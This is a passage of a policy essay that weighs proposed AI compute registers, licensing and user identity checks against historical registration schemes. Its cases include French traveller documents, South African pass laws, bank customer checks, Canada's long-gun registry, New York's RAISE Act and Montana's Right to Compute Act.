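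The court sent Ory's summons to the town hall of the municipality to which he was attached, but he did not collect his post there, so he missed his trial. The documents and the attachment were supposed to make travellers easy to contact. One case cannot show how often they failed to do so, but it shows that a register can contain the address the law requires and still be useless for reaching the person.

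French courts reduced the fine to €100 and then €50 but upheld the conviction. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Ory's complaint because he had filed it too late, so he went to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In March 2014 the Committee found that France had violated his freedom of movement (*Communication No. 1960/2010*). It called on France to clear his criminal record, compensate him and review the law. The Committee's findings carry weight but do not bind a state as a court judgment does.

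The Committee accepted, as the Constitutional Council had, that the state needs to be able to identify and contact people who move around. The Council had objected to a three-monthly stamp backed by prison. Ory had only been fined, but the Committee still found that France had not shown a need either for such frequent stamps or for making a missed stamp a criminal offence.

The Committee did not rule on discrimination. One member, Fabián Omar Salvioli, thought it should have, and argued that attachment to a municipality already gave the state the link it needed. This is a stricter proportionality test than the Council had used, because it depends on whether a milder measure would have achieved the same purpose.

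Jean-Claude P.'s case then returned to the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, which had referred the constitutional question. As a fairground trader he held a special livret, so the end of the carnet had not helped him. In *N° 359223* (2014), decided that November, the court upheld his duty to hold the livret but found the fines for not having or showing it disproportionate, and gave the prime minister two months to repeal them.

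Fairground traders therefore still had a legal duty to hold a document, but faced neither of these fines if they ignored it. The ruling covered only the special livret, because the man who brought the case had no standing to challenge the rules for others. People who lived in caravans could have made the same argument about their own fines, but only in a separate case.

Parliament repealed the whole 1969 law in January 2017 as part of an act on equality and citizenship. Travellers without a fixed address now use the same system as other people with no stable home, and can usually receive post through a municipal welfare office. This repeal supports Salvioli's argument, since the state evidently decided it could stay in touch with travellers without circulation documents.

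### What the documents cost travellers

The available figures suggest that French courts convicted few people for travelling without a livret. The Conseil constitutionnel's commentary cites 19 convictions in the official justice statistics for 2010. Seventeen led to fines, averaging €129 and totalling about €2,200. South Africa had hundreds of thousands of pass-law prosecutions in its peak year, far more even allowing for the much smaller population that needed a livret.

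The commentary gives no such figure for the carnet, which carried the prison sentence. Its figure for the livret may not include people like Ory, who had a document without a valid stamp. None of the three rulings measured how often police stopped travellers, how far people had to go for a stamp or how much work they lost. Those burdens may well have been greater than the fines, because a carnet holder who obeyed the law still had to report four times a year.

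Ory told the Committee that the gendarmerie's file on people without a fixed home held more than 200,000 records, and that each visit for a stamp let officials check whether the holder was on the wanted list. He also cited a 1992 internal gendarmerie document on crime among "non-sedentary ethnic minorities". It reminded staff that they could ask travellers for their circulation papers without following any particular procedure, while identity checks on settled people had to follow the code of criminal procedure.

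This evidence comes from one side of a dispute, but it raises serious doubt about the purpose the Council had accepted. If the gendarmerie used the documents mainly to watch a group it suspected of crime, keeping in contact was only part of what they were for. Ory also pointed out that homeless people and people living on barges needed no circulation document, although they could also be hard to find. France replied that the rules followed from an itinerant way of life, not membership of a community, and that some travellers valued the documents as identity papers.

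Officials had also known about the problems since at least 2009, when France's anti-discrimination authority recommended that the government end the three-monthly stamp and replace prison with fines. The government conceded that the law was unfavourable to travellers and said it wanted to reform parts of it, but introduced no bill before the Council ruled.

### Four questions for a compute register

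The French cases suggest four questions about any duty to register:

- What is the register for?
- Do the categories in the rule relate to that purpose?
- How often do people have to renew?
- How severe is the penalty?

Suppose a country requires every company that uses more than 1,000 H100s, or the equivalent, to register its name, its owners and a contact person. Officials must accept every complete form. They want to reach the company quickly if somebody steals one of its AI models. Companies with annual revenue below €5 million have to confirm their details every three months, and larger ones once a year. A manager who misses a deadline can go to prison for up to a year.

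A list of names and contacts is enough for this fairly modest purpose. It would not be enough if the government later said that the register was meant to prevent dangerous training runs, because officials who must accept every complete form cannot stop a run. The government would then have to require licences, a much heavier restriction that would need its own justification.

A threshold of 1,000 chips is reasonably connected to the purpose, because companies with more compute can train models that are more worth stealing, but revenue has very little connection to it. The government could argue that small companies move and change staff more often, so their details go out of date sooner. That is a better argument than any the Council accepted for sorting travellers by income, but revenue is still a crude substitute for asking whether a company's details have changed.

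Asking that directly would also improve the renewal rule. If 300 small companies and 100 large ones had to register, they would file 1,300 confirmations a year, mostly to report that nothing had changed. Requiring one confirmation a year from each company would cut this to 400. The government could also require companies to report changes within two weeks, which would add some filings but keep the register more accurate. Under the quarterly rule, if a company's contact person left the day after a confirmation, the wrong name could stay on file for nearly three months.

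Prison for a missed deadline would almost certainly fail the French test, but the fines that the Conseil d'Etat rejected are a poor guide to what a company should pay. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s cost €2,000 an hour, so a €1,500 fine would be less than the price of one hour's computing. The penalty would have to rise with the size of the company to have any effect. The rule should also treat late forms differently from false ones, since only somebody who lies about the owners is clearly trying to defeat the register.

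A company could not use the French rulings directly to challenge a limit on how many chips it may use, because the rulings protect people's freedom of movement and such a limit does not stop anyone from travelling. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Observation générale No 27* (1999) calls freedom of movement an indispensable condition for a person's free development.

In France, the company would instead have to rely on other rights, such as the freedom to run a business, property or privacy. The equality test would be easier to apply, because French companies can also invoke equality before the law. A court might still allow the government more discretion than it had over travellers, since a quarterly form is a minor expense for a company that rents 1,000 chips.

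### Montana's right to compute

Montana has tried to protect computing directly. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts use similar language when reviewing restrictions on fundamental rights, and governments often lose those cases.

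The Act covers almost anything that stores or processes data, from sensors and software to networks, and it names permits and tests among the government actions it limits. A compelling interest must be "of the highest order", and the government must be unable to achieve it by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
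- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing nuisances, in the legal sense, caused by the physical infrastructure of data centres

The list is open, so Montana could argue that preventing the theft of AI models also counts.

On paper, Montana's test protects computing more strongly than the Constitutional Council protected travellers. The Council accepted the duty to carry a document without asking whether attachment to a municipality would have been enough. Montana would have to show why a milder measure would not work, which for the hypothetical register means explaining why it could not simply ask data-centre operators for their largest customers' contact details. The state might first argue that a form which officials must accept does not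 restrict computing at all, but a ban on starting work before registering makes that argument harder.

The Act protects use by the owner of computing resources and the owner's "invitees", a property-law term for people allowed onto someone's premises. A customer who rents chips over the internet is presumably an invitee, but the Act does not define the word. It also protects use only for lawful purposes, and the state can change what is lawful.

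The Act is an ordinary statute. Its opening section ties the right to compute to the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution, but the courts have the final say on what the constitution means. Unless they accept that connection, a later legislature could pass a compute licensing law and exempt it from the Act. The Act binds cities and counties much more firmly. It does not override federal law, so it would not exempt anyone from chip export licensing or the cloud customer-identification rules proposed in 2024.

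Its early effects have been local. After Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, a petition to require that two-thirds of county voters approve any such project gathered more than 7,000 signatures. Vanderby (2026), in *How Montana’s ‘Right to Compute Act’ stymies data center regulation*, reports that the county's commissioners were unsure whether they could regulate the development. Their chair, Mark Morse, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do." Even before a court applies it, a broad legal test can therefore discourage regulation, including rules that a court might have upheld.

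The idea has had some support elsewhere. *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, from the James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a right to compute. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records that the state's House passed a bill on the subject in March 2026. The Senate sent it for further study in May.

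A lawsuit in Missoula may test Montana's Act. CubCloud AI, a local company, sued the city on 4 November 2026 over a zoning change that blocks data-centre development within city limits. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the council adopted the change in October to close what city staff called a "loophole". According to *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (MATR, 2026), which dates the change to 2025, the old rules allowed data centres that took up less than half of a building, and CubCloud's equipment took up about 20 percent. The new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment, so the company can no longer rely on its small share of the floor.

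CubCloud says that the city has no compelling interest in stopping it from expanding and that the rule is not narrowly tailored. Its lawyer, Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute, argues that a blanket restriction that covers CubCloud cannot be aimed at noise, light or pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The city could reply that preventing nuisances from data centres is one of the interests the Act lists, but it would still have to explain why it needed to restrict all data centres when it could have set a noise limit.

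The city attorney told reporters that Missoula would defend the change, and the courts do not appear to have ruled yet. A decision would show how strictly Montana's judges interpret "narrowly tailored". It would be less relevant to a compute register or licence, because the dispute is over where a company may put its machines, and the city has not asked who uses them.

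## How far the comparison holds

New York is about to start a register much like the hypothetical one tested above against the French rulings. Large developers of frontier AI models must register by 1 January 2027, when the state's RAISE Act takes effect. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened an online portal for them on 10 November. The requirement applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

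Few companies can meet the first condition. One H100 chip at full speed would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer would need at least 3,200 chips to finish in a year. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $56 million, and probably two or three times as much in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. The state has not named the companies it expects to register, but ten or so is a reasonable guess.

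### New York's short register

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires each developer to file its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and to renew the filing every two years, or sooner if something important changes. The section forbids a company to operate a frontier model without a current filing but gives officials no power to reject a complete one, so this is registration, not licensing. Officials do decide what information the form must contain, and could ask for more later.

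The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The state will also publish a list of the companies that have filed, and a well-known developer may care more about being left off that list than about the fine.

The companies share the cost of running the scheme, so if it cost $5 million a year and ten companies registered, each would pay $500,000. The staff is small so far. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the first appointment in September, and *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement team in November. South Africa's Central Reference Bureau fell far behind with 130 people working on fingerprints alone, but one clerk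 could keep ten company records up to date, so South Africa's experience is almost irrelevant to this register.

The comparison is much more relevant to identity checks on people who use AI models. The largest services have hundreds of millions of users. If a company checked 100 million people and wrongly refused one in 200, it would shut out 500,000 entitled users. That is more than five times the number of people South Africa's aid-centre officials decided not to prosecute in 1977, although losing an account does far less harm than an arrest. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each wrongful refusal would take 125,000 hours, about a year's work for 60 people.

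### Six points of comparison

Compute rules vary so much that a single comparison with the pass laws would be misleading. The table separates rules for companies that make, export or host AI hardware and models from checks on people who use the models.

| | South African passes | Rules for developers, exporters and data centres | Identity checks on model users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number registered | Every African adult, about 5 million in the early 1950s | About ten developers in New York, and many more exporters | Possibly hundreds of millions |
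| What is controlled | Where a person may live and work | Chips, computing time and large models | Use of an online service |
| Need driving evasion | Wages, a home, keeping a family together | Profit, and keeping up with competitors | Work and convenience, occasionally crime |
| Substitutes | Almost none | Weaker chips, Chinese chips, renting abroad | Rival services and open-weight models |
| Harm from one evasion | Usually none | Small for one chip, but it adds up | Usually none, but occasionally severe |
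| Legitimacy among those regulated | Very low | Mixed at home, low among forbidden buyers | Mixed, and little studied |

Workers under the pass laws had a much stronger need to evade them than chip smugglers have to evade controls. By Lange's figures, a man from Lebowa could more than triple his yearly income by working illegally in Johannesburg, while chip smugglers have worked for markups as low as 28 percent. A government could plausibly seize enough chips to make smuggling at that markup unprofitable, so compute rules should be easier to enforce in this respect.

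A single evasion can do far more harm under compute licensing than it did under the pass laws. A woman who cleaned houses in Johannesburg without a permit hurt nobody, and the state functioned for decades with many people living in its cities illegally. Smuggled chips matter roughly in proportion to their number, so a rule that stops half of them still achieves something. But if the aim is to keep a dangerous model from someone who would use it for a major attack, stopping 99 of 100 such people may not be enough. South Africa never came close to that rate even with police in the streets, so there is reason to doubt that account checks alone could reach it.

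The pass laws had exceptionally little legitimacy. On 21 March 1960, police at Sharpeville killed 69 people in a crowd protesting against them. Officials licensing compute can expect a fair amount of cooperation from most American chip companies, which have a reputation to protect, but very little from a dealer in Shenzhen, who has no say in American law.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Someone an AI company turns away can download an open-weight model and use it without an account. These models are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.

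Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The true gap may be somewhat longer, because developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

Open-weight models are also cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 when Moonshot launched it (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Customers also don't depend on the company that made the model. Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it ran out of computing capacity. It still planned to release the weights within days so that other organisations could host the model (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

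Open-weight models help entitled users who lose access. The Russian in New Zealand who lost his Claude account could switch to one about as good as the best models of last summer, while a man expelled from Johannesburg had no equivalent city to go to. Attackers can use these models too. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which one turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, which no check on accounts could have prevented.

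An account rule therefore mostly delays access to new capabilities. If open-weight models are three to six months behind, the delay can last about that long. It could be valuable if software companies use the time to repair the flaws that the new models can find, but permanent identity checks on hundreds of millions of people are hard to justify for such a short delay.

Hardware rules would not easily close this gap. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 14 H100s. Renting those chips would cost $28 an hour at the price assumed above. Fourteen chips are less than 2 percent of the threshold in the November cloud rule, and lowering the threshold that far would cover a great many ordinary businesses. The other possibility is to restrict the release of weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated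 a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### What bank customer checks have achieved

Banks are a closer precedent for account checks than pass offices are, because private companies do the checking for the state. American banks have had to keep records for investigators since 1970 and to run formal programmes to identify customers since shortly after the September 2001 attacks.

The costs are moderate but uneven. GAO estimated that complying with anti-money-laundering rules in 2018 cost 11 American banks between about $14,000 and $21 million each. This was around 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and under 1 percent at the three largest. Verifying customers' identities made up 29 percent of the compliance cost on average. Worldwide estimates of $200 billion a year or more come mainly from surveys by firms that sell compliance software, which have an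 interest in high estimates.

Some of the burden also falls on lawful customers. In another GAO survey, about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered risky. In a 2017 World Bank survey, a fifth of adults without an account at a financial institution gave a lack of documents as one reason. Like South African employers under the pass laws, banks have an incentive to turn away anyone who might expose them to a fine.

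South Africa offers one of the better remedies. After apartheid, new bank rules required proof of address, which many people in informal settlements did not have. In 2004 the government exempted small accounts from the address check but limited their balances and payments. Banks opened about six million accounts of a new basic type in four years, though many soon fell out of use. The exemption worked as a threshold, sparing the people least able to launder large sums.

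The effect on crime is poorly measured. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that authorities worldwide recover about $3 billion of the $3 trillion in criminal proceeds each year, or 0.1 percent, and that companies spend roughly 100 times the amount recovered on compliance. The figures for total proceeds and compliance costs are very rough guesses. Recovered money is also a poor measure of success, since it leaves out crimes that people gave up because they could not hide the profits.

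There is better evidence that the checks move dirty money around. Economists found that bank deposits in Colombia fell in areas with heavy drug trafficking after stricter rules began in 2008, which suggests the checks had some effect. But the banks that lost these deposits then lent less elsewhere, which hurt firms with no part in the drug trade, and the study does not show that trafficking declined.

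Criminals can also pass an identity check by acting through a company. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this by posing as would-be clients and emailing thousands of firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Cloud providers would face the same problem whenever they had to identify a corporate customer's owners.

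Banks' identity checks largely confirm the lessons about over-refusal and false qualifications. But they weaken any prediction that large-scale identity checks must end in mass punishment or collapse, because the banking rules have lasted for decades and most customers put up with them.

### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 required gun owners to get a licence by 2001 and to register every gun by 2003, including ordinary rifles and shotguns ("long guns"). These owners were voters in a democracy, and most did not need a gun to survive, so the registry is an example of how a large enrolment can turn out without the conditions that made passes so hated.

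Canada's firearms program at first cost far more than forecast. *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2002) describes a forecast of C$119 million in spending and C$117 million in fees, for a net cost of C$2 million. By March 2005 the net cost had reached C$946 million, according to *Canadian Firearms Program* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2006).

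That is 473 times the forecast, but the ratio is misleading because the forecast was a small difference between two large numbers. Total spending was C$1,045 million, about nine times the original figure. The forecast given to Parliament had left out C$126 million for prisons and parole, and adding that to the original figure reduces the ratio to about four. All of these figures cover licensing as well as registration, so the exact cost of setting up the long-gun registry is unknown.

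Paperwork caused much of the trouble. Officials had expected mistakes in 20 percent of licence applications and 40 percent of registrations, but found them in about 90 percent. They had allowed C$4.60 to process a registration but later raised this to C$16.28 for an owner's first gun. Five provinces refused to administer the programme. By 1999, officials had ordered more than 1,000 changes to the computer system. As with Lemmer's fingerprints, the planners had badly underestimated the work each record would create.

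To meet the deadline, officials accepted incomplete forms and planned to correct them when a gun changed hands. When staff and volunteers checked about 142,000 guns for the first time, they corrected the make for 12 percent and the serial number for 3 percent. Only 0.1 percent were in the wrong legal class, so the records were much better for deciding which licence an owner needed than for tracing a particular gun. The post office could not deliver 23 percent of the notices telling owners that a registration had lapsed or been cancelled.

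The programme's reported speed was also unreliable. Officials told Parliament that in 2003–04 they had met their target of processing registrations within 30 days, but the auditors found that 45 percent had taken longer. Officials had left out cases that needed an eligibility investigation, much as an export-licensing average leaves out applications still waiting for a decision.

Compliance seems to have been high. Canadian officials estimated that almost 90 percent of gun owners had followed the licensing rules, although they later stopped publishing the estimate because its basis was out of date. The *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010) by the RCMP, the national police force that had taken over the programme, gives a figure of 7.36 million registered guns for March 2009. That would be 93 percent of the 7.9 million guns the government thought Canadians owned in 2001. But a year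 earlier the government had used an estimate of 5.9 million, so the true registration rate is unknown. From 2006, an amnesty also protected some owners of unregistered long guns from prosecution.

The evidence on the registry's usefulness is mixed. Police searched it 9,806 times a day in 2009, up from 1,811 in 2003, and 81 percent of trained officers in a survey said it had helped in major operations. But many forces had programmed their computers to search it automatically with every routine check. Only 271 of the daily searches were by a gun's serial number. Most of the others were by a person's name, and a list of licence holders could provide some of the same information.

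*A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* (Langmann, 2025) reviews five homicide studies that cover the 1995 law. One found fewer gun homicides and four found no effect, but three of those four are Langmann's own, so the two studies by other researchers are split. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) found no overall benefit for male suicide rates, because other methods replaced firearms among older men. None of these studies separates the effect of registration from that of the licensing and screening that came with it.

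According to RCMP records, the law ending long-gun registration took effect on 5 April 2012. By then the expensive part, building the register, was over. Maclean's' *Savings would fall between $1.6 million and $4-million* describes a report to the police that put the saving from abolition at no more than C$4.025 million a year, mainly because the licensing staff and computers would still be needed. Governments considering a large register should therefore focus on the cost of building it, since abolishing it later recovers little.

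The Canadian case confirms the South African lessons about enrolment and outdated records in a setting without racial domination. It weakens the lesson about evasion, because most owners appear to have complied with a rule that many of them disliked. This suggests that desperate need and an illegitimate government did more than registration itself to cause illegal residence on the scale seen in South African towns.

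### Does the comparison trivialise apartheid?

Comparing chip licences to pass laws risks turning the suffering of millions of people into a management lesson for some of the world's richest companies. It also gives those companies a slogan, since an industry lobbyist could call a licensing bill "a pass law for computers" and defend profits by borrowing the moral authority of people who went to jail.

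The second danger is more serious, and the evidence does not support the lobbyist. The pass laws were wrong because of their purpose and what they did to people, and neither applies to a company that has to wait for permission to sell a processor. Where Canada or the banks provide evidence of the same problem, such as mistakes in forms, they are the better example.

The South African record is still useful because it shows what officials can do with a permit system when the people under it have no vote and little access to the courts. This is relevant to identity checks on foreigners, who also cannot vote in the country whose rules exclude them, though they stand to lose much less.

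### Injustice and bad administration

Another objection is that the pass laws failed because they were unjust, so their failure is not evidence about registers. Injustice does explain a good deal of the evasion. People who would have gone hungry at home had good reason to ignore the law, and few of their neighbours would have reported them.

The injustice of the pass laws does not explain the backlog in Pretoria. An expert who could classify 30 sets of fingerprints a day would have been no faster under a just government. South African drivers also forged licences, although the driving test was not especially unjust. A useful way to tell whether a problem came from that injustice is to check whether it also occurs in Canada or in banking. Slow enrolment, stale addresses and companies that refuse lawful customers all do. Compute rules are unlikely to lead to hundreds of thousands of prosecutions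 a year, which occurred in neither of those cases.

The pass laws probably kept millions of people out of the towns, even though their injustice made them expensive. The objection therefore also rests on a doubtful premise, that the laws failed.

### The registers nobody writes about

Infamous systems are a biased sample. Suppose 200 registers have existed and ten ended in disaster. A historian who studies only those ten will find failure every time, although the true rate is 5 percent. Denmark has given every resident a number since 1968 and expects people to report a change of address within days. Most do, and the register attracts little attention.

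The hardest objection to answer is that the cases compared here probably overrepresent failure, because well-run registers leave fewer scandals, inquiries and angry memoranda. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often registers fail. They can still show how a register fails, and a designer can then check whether the same conditions are present.

Denmark's register works partly because residents need an up-to-date entry to get a doctor, a school place and their post, which gives them a reason to correct it themselves. A company's only reason to report a new shareholder to a compute register is to avoid a fine. Compute registers would probably work better if registration brought some benefit, such as faster export licences or early warning of attacks on AI developers.

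An unobtrusive register can also come under the control of a different government. The Netherlands had an excellent population register when Germany invaded in 1940, and the occupiers used it to find Jews. The Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians dispute how much of the difference the register explains, but it clearly helped the killers. A list of ten AI companies carries no comparable danger, but a database linking hundreds of millions of passports to people's private conversations with AI models could be very dangerous under a hostile government.

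### Whom a threshold spares

Defenders of compute rules can reply that a high threshold removes most of these worries, and for New York's register they are largely right. No student or small business will have to fill in the form, because companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models do not count as frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

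A threshold may also fail to cover important models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is one-seventeenth of New York's limit, yet the model scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier and used perhaps 11 times as much compute. If regulators respond by lowering the limit, the rules will cover more companies and require more record-keeping.

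In 2001, Canada's Department of Justice told the government that it had meant to concentrate on the minority of gun owners who posed a high risk, but had ended up regulating all of them closely. It blamed partner agencies, some of which regarded any use of firearms as a "questionable activity". Compute licensing could widen in the same way. A threshold written into law is harder to drift away from than an intention, but only if the legislature, not the agency, must approve any change.

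The reply fails completely for identity checks on model users, because these checks usually have no threshold. A company could create one by letting people use ordinary features without identification and asking for documents only when they want a capability that could do serious damage. Far fewer people would then have to prove who they are, and the company could afford to have a person read each appeal.
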